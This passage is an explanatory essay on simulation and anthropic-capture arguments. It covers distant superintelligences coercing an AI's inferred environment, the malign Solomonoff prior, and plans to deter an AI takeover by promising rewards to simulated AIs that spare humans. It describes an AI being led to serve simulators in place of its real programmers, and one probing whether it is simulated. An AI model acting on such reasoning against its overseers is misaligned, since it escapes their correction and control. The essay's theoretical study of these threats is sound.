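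Other simulators may want Ann to refuse. Suppose they reward a simulated Ann with 1,000 for refusing. The total gain from conceding, summed over the real Ann and all her simulations, then depends on how many of these rival simulators there are.

| Rival simulations per real agent | Gain from conceding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | Concede |
| 0.005 | 4 | Concede |
| 0.009 | 0 | Either |
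| 0.01 | −1 | Refuse |
| 0.02 | −11 | Refuse |

When the two groups are the same size, their rewards cancel and only the loss from conceding is left, so Ann can decide as if no simulators existed. The same is true if she has no idea which group is larger. But large rewards magnify the effect of even slight evidence about which is larger. If both rewards were a million, a 1% surplus on one side would be worth 100 units, a hundred times what she loses by conceding.

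### Why the number of simulations is not a given

k depends on what simulators expect agents like Ann to do, so she can't just look it up and then decide. If agents never concede, simulators who want concessions have no reason to run simulations, so k is zero and refusing is right. If agents concede whenever the offer is good enough, simulators who value concessions highly will run enough simulations to make it good enough, and conceding is right. Each pattern sustains itself, so the probability that Ann is simulated is partly the outcome of a game between her and the simulators.

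The simulators also have to give something up. To win Ann over, they need kB, the reward they provide for each real agent who concedes, to be at least c, what she loses by conceding, measured by her own values. They also have to run the simulations. The deal appeals to them only if they value the concession more than she does, or if her reward happens to take few of their resources to provide.

They would do even better if they ran no simulations but Ann believed they had. She can't see whether they have run any, so she should expect them to cheat unless she can predict them well enough to know that they won't. In a discussion of *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025), its author similarly said that distant agents have no motive to bribe a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) until it can verify that they have done so.

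### The most probable environment

*Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes an attack that requires no reward. Some proposed AI designs refer to the causes of what the AI observes. Designers might tell an AI to work out who is typing its instructions and do what that person really wants. A distant superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, could simulate this AI so many times that the AI concluded it was probably in a simulation. The superintelligence would decide who was typing in the simulation, and the AI would serve that person instead of its real programmers.

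Yudkowsky expects the attack to work by default under three conditions:

- The AI reasons about what causes its observations.
- It expects distant superintelligences to care about what happens in its future light cone, and to choose as though their decisions also settled what accurate models of them predict.
- A false belief about its surroundings can change what it tries to achieve.

The second condition takes the place of a signal. The superintelligence can't reach the AI, but the AI is trying to predict what the superintelligence will do. If the AI predicts well, the superintelligence can treat its own decision to run simulations as determining what the AI will believe. It could gain the AI's whole future light cone just by simulating some young AIs.

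Yudkowsky advises keeping any AI with limited tasks from thinking about distant superintelligences at all. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that this seems futile, since people can imagine such scenarios and a sophisticated AI will too. He was more hopeful about ordinary learning. An AI that is 99.999% sure it is in a simulation might make tens of thousands of mistakes, but he hoped it would learn that it isn't in one after the hundredth time that nothing strange happened. The reply was that the AI may not be mistaken. If a superintelligence really is running a million simulations of it, a safeguard that removes only false beliefs won't remove the AI's belief that it is in a simulation.

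Whether experience helps depends on what the simulators do after they interfere. Suppose there are 1,000 simulations for each real AI, and that after each important decision the simulators interfere in 10% of the remaining simulations and then shut those down. After 66 uneventful decisions, fewer than one undisturbed simulation is left per real AI. But Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes Wei Dai's suggestion that the simulators could restart each finished run from a copy of the world in which nobody has interfered. There would then always be 1,000 simulations per real AI, and an AI that counted them all would keep expecting interference about 10% of the time, however often it was wrong. Christiano regards this way of counting as itself a critical failure of learning.

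### A preference for simple worlds

Christiano has also argued that distant agents might influence a reasoner who merely prefers simple explanations. The argument concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. The weight of a string of data x is

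Σ 2^(−length of p in bits)

where the sum runs over every program p that prints x. Suppose the data so far are 0101, and that only two programs fit. One is 20 bits long and continues with 0, and the other is 26 bits long and continues with 1. The first has 2⁶, or 64, times the weight, so the next digit is 0 with probability 98.5%.

The method ignores how long a program takes to run, so a very short program may describe the laws of a whole universe and run it until life evolves. Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out how its inhabitants could then interfere:

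1. They discover that their universe has simple laws, and realise that a program that runs it and reads off some part of it carries weight in other people's predictions.
2. They work out which parts would be easiest for such a program to read.
3. They look for important decisions elsewhere that rely on Solomonoff induction, and write in those places exactly what the decision-maker has observed so far.
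4. At a crucial moment they write something false, which shifts the prediction in a direction they like.

We could do this too. One of the programs simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. People could control what that program printed by moving the iron, though it is too complicated to have much weight.

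The inhabitants' program has to compete with the true explanation of the data. If the data come from a camera on Earth, the true program must describe our physics and specify where the camera is, which takes many bits. If it needs 1,000 bits and the inhabitants' program needs 990, the inhabitants' program has 1,024 times the weight. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify a universe with such inhabitants. The inhabitants could also ignore data that nobody uses for important decisions. Xu estimates that only one in a million to one in a billion universes would use a version of the method that favours them, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. By concentrating on those universes and decisions, they could increase their program's weight by a factor of between a billion and a trillion, which is equivalent to shortening it by 30 to 40 bits.

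Critics object that a program that predicts correctly and then switches to false predictions seems to need extra instructions for the change, which would make it longer than one that stays accurate. Xu replies convincingly that the program contains no such instructions, because the inhabitants decide for themselves when to deceive. Another objection is that the inhabitants would evolve too late to control the places that are easiest to read, and would never find out which place anyone was reading. But they could write in many places at once, and a camera on Earth isn't easy to specify either.

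A more serious problem is that the inhabitants would have to simulate or predict a great many other universes in detail, and Xu accepts that this might take more resources than the influence was worth. Inhabitants of different universes would also want different things. Xu answers that weight halves with every extra bit, so the simplest universe with interested inhabitants may dominate any one decision. If a hundred universes were tied, the inhabitants of each could try to influence the decision with a probability of 1%, and so avoid getting in the others' way.

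Wyeth once thought the argument was wrong because, if a sound method predicts that simulators will interfere, people should predict it too. He changed his mind because Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. It treats a view from inside a star or a dust cloud as an ordinary possibility, so it assigns low probability to data from a thinking machine. A universe full of agents who care about thinking machines would be a simple explanation for such data. Wyeth compares this to arguing that a thinking being is so unlikely that another thinking being must have arranged it. He still guesses that the method would not be vulnerable in practice, since the other universe must be simple, develop life early, have vast computing power and contain agents who care about places they will never see.

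No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly. The weight it gives a program also depends on the language the program is written in, and a program that is 20 bits longer in one language than in another gets a weight about a million times smaller. Defenders reply that predictions in different languages converge as data accumulate, and that computers can approximate the method. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these replies are in tension, because the approximations don't always converge. A flaw in the ideal method is therefore a reason to check a practical one for the same flaw, but it doesn't show that the flaw is there.

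### An oracle that reports only probabilities

Matolcsi's *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* makes the argument using simulations, without the programs. In its story, people facing hostile aliens ask a machine whether their president will approve of the decision ten years after going to war or giving in. On ordinary grounds, the machine favours war. But it reasons that for every real machine facing such a question, there may be millions of simulations that take little compute, and that most simulators probably have values closer to the aliens'. Those simulators would show it a satisfied president after a surrender and an unhappy one after a war. The machine therefore honestly predicts that people will be happier if they give in.

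The people affected may judge the odds of a simulation differently. A farmer who loses his land under the treaty might object that nobody would simulate his life in detail just to influence a machine. The machine could reply that a simulation would need only the one sentence he has said to it, so he probably doesn't exist beyond that sentence.

Matolcsi thinks the people's main mistake was to ask for a probability instead of weighing each possibility by how much depended on it. Suppose there are 1,000 simulations for each real machine, and that the right decision is worth a million units in reality but only 100 in each simulation. The simulations add up to 100,000 units, so the people should act as though they are real, even if they are 99.9% sure that they aren't. This is the earlier inequality with a larger c. Matolcsi allows elsewhere that the same weighing can also favor acting as though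 they are simulated, since the simulators may live in a universe so much bigger than ours that a tiny share of it would outweigh everything here.

### Promises to simulate later

In his essay on sparing lives, Matolcsi proposes a use for anthropic capture. If people build a safe superintelligence, they would later simulate many societies in which an AI takes over. A simulated AI that left its humans in peace, and permanently committed to doing so, would receive ten real planets. One that harmed them, or tried to find out whether it was in a simulation before making the commitment, would get at best a computer to run on. An AI that had taken over the real Earth might then spare its inhabitants, because it couldn't tell whether it was in a simulation.

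Here c is one planet and B is ten, so sparing people pays if k is above 0.1. Suppose a fraction p of civilisations like ours succeed and each runs n simulations. For every real takeover there are then

k = pn / (1 − p)

simulated ones. If half succeed and run two simulations each, k is 2, and the AI should be two-thirds confident that it is simulated. If only one in a million succeeds, each has to run about 100,000 simulations and set aside a million planets.

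Nate Soares had already objected to similar plans, arguing that humanity's chances may be far worse than that. If success were as unlikely as winning 75 coin tosses in a row, the survivors could hardly spare a single star for the others. By the formula, each would have to give up about 4 × 10²² planets, or roughly four for every star within reach. Matolcsi replies that the relevant chance is the chance that civilisations broadly like ours succeed, starting from perhaps 200 years ago, and he doesn't believe it is so small. Soares also doubted that the survivors would know what the AI wanted, or would choose to spend their resources this way.

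Other critics argued that the AI may be able to work out whether it is real or simulated. Suppose 100,000 kinds of AI seem possible, but only ten ever take over a real planet, once each. The simulators don't know which ten, so they pick 1,000 kinds at random and simulate each of them once. An AI that is equally ignorant should expect 100 simulations for each real AI, and should accept the offer. Now suppose the AI can work out which ten kinds really occur, and finds that it is one of them. The simulators probably missed its kind, since they ran an average of only 0.01 simulations per kind. This average is below the 0.1 the AI needs to accept the offer, so it refuses.

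Matolcsi responded that a newly built AI would have no better idea of what really occurs than the simulators, who would have superintelligent help. The simulators could also tamper with a simulated AI's calculations, so an AI that concluded it was real couldn't fully trust the result. He agrees that an AI would grow more confident of being real as it spread through space, because few simulators would simulate so much. This is why his rules require the commitment to come first. The plan therefore depends on an AI choosing not to investigate whether it is real, even though a great deal depends on the answer and the AI may prefer to find out.

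Sparing people could also make the AI give up more than a planet if it delayed the AI's expansion, since galaxies pass out of reach every year. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI up to one part in a hundred million of the reachable resources if rival civilisations are expanding too. He would have the simulators offer more to make up for this loss. The offer would also do little to prevent deaths during the takeover itself, when an AI in a hurry might kill many people to be sure of winning.

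*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* proposes that simulators reward any powerful agent that treats weaker ones kindly, and alter even its grasp of logic so that it can never be sure that no one is more powerful than it is. Matolcsi objects that an AI that accepts that it has simulators still has to guess what they want, a problem that also applies to his own plan. The simulators might care about humans, octopuses or unbroken rocks, and an AI that can't trust its own logic has no basis for choosing among these. He suggests starting with nearby possibilities, in which people and AIs from the same history win in different branches, because each side could then estimate fairly well what the other values.

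*If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* argues that any simulation of our period would be useful to agents who bargain with others they can't contact, because it would show who ends up with power and what they want. A sceptic in the discussion pointed out that nobody has a decision theory good enough to show that such bargains make sense. There are also too many civilisations to simulate them all, so each has an incentive to benefit from the others' generosity without being generous itself. The post's defenders suggested rewarding only those civilisations that reward the ones they simulate, which might work if all the civilisations settled on the same rule.

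### Refusing to let one's evidence be bought

Ann could make it a policy to ignore anyone who simulates her to change what she does. If simulators can predict this, they gain nothing by simulating her for that purpose, so they won't.

Refusing to concede works better against threats than against offers. Suppose the simulators plan to take 1,000 units from each simulated Ann who doesn't concede. With k at 0.01, she would do better to concede once the simulations exist, since she would lose 1 unit by conceding and 10 by refusing. But if they know that she will refuse anyway, they have no reason to run the simulations, and she loses nothing. If they offer her 1,000 units instead, her refusal also stops the simulations, but she gives up a net gain of 9. Matolcsi presents his own plan as an offer partly because Soares may be right that a clever AI would refuse to give in to threats.

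The policy can fail if the simulators predict her badly or don't care what she does. They would then carry out the threat, and refusing would leave her 9 units worse off than conceding. If she follows CDT, she may not refuse at all. By the time she chooses, the number of simulations no longer depends on her, so she will concede if she thinks it is high enough. To refuse, she would have to have bound herself before the simulators made their decision.

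Readers of Wyeth's essay disagreed about whether any decision theory could help. One argued that an agent can refuse to act on the simulators' wishes, knowing that they will try to influence it only if it would give in. Another replied that an agent needs beliefs before it can choose anything, and that manipulated beliefs seem just like any others. Ann can refuse an offer only if she recognises it as one, which she can't do if all she has is a prediction that war will end badly.

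She could protect herself more thoroughly by giving no weight to any hypothesis on which she is simulated, but she would then be wrong whenever she was simulated. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT who ruled out being the predictor's simulation would take both boxes and usually miss the million, and the two programs that gave to charity in Cecile's simulations would stop cooperating. Some designers might also want an AI to be open to distant influence. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) considered this as a fallback for people who can't specify good values. Their AI would take its aims partly from what it believed superintelligences elsewhere would want.

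Under a narrower policy, Ann would ignore only simulators who want to change her choice, and cooperate with those who want to predict it. Newcomb's predictor would simulate her whichever boxes she takes, because it wants to learn what she will do, so ignoring it would deter nothing. She can apply this policy when she knows why someone would simulate her. With a distant agent she usually has to guess, and an agent that wanted to change her choice would prefer her to think it was only predicting it.
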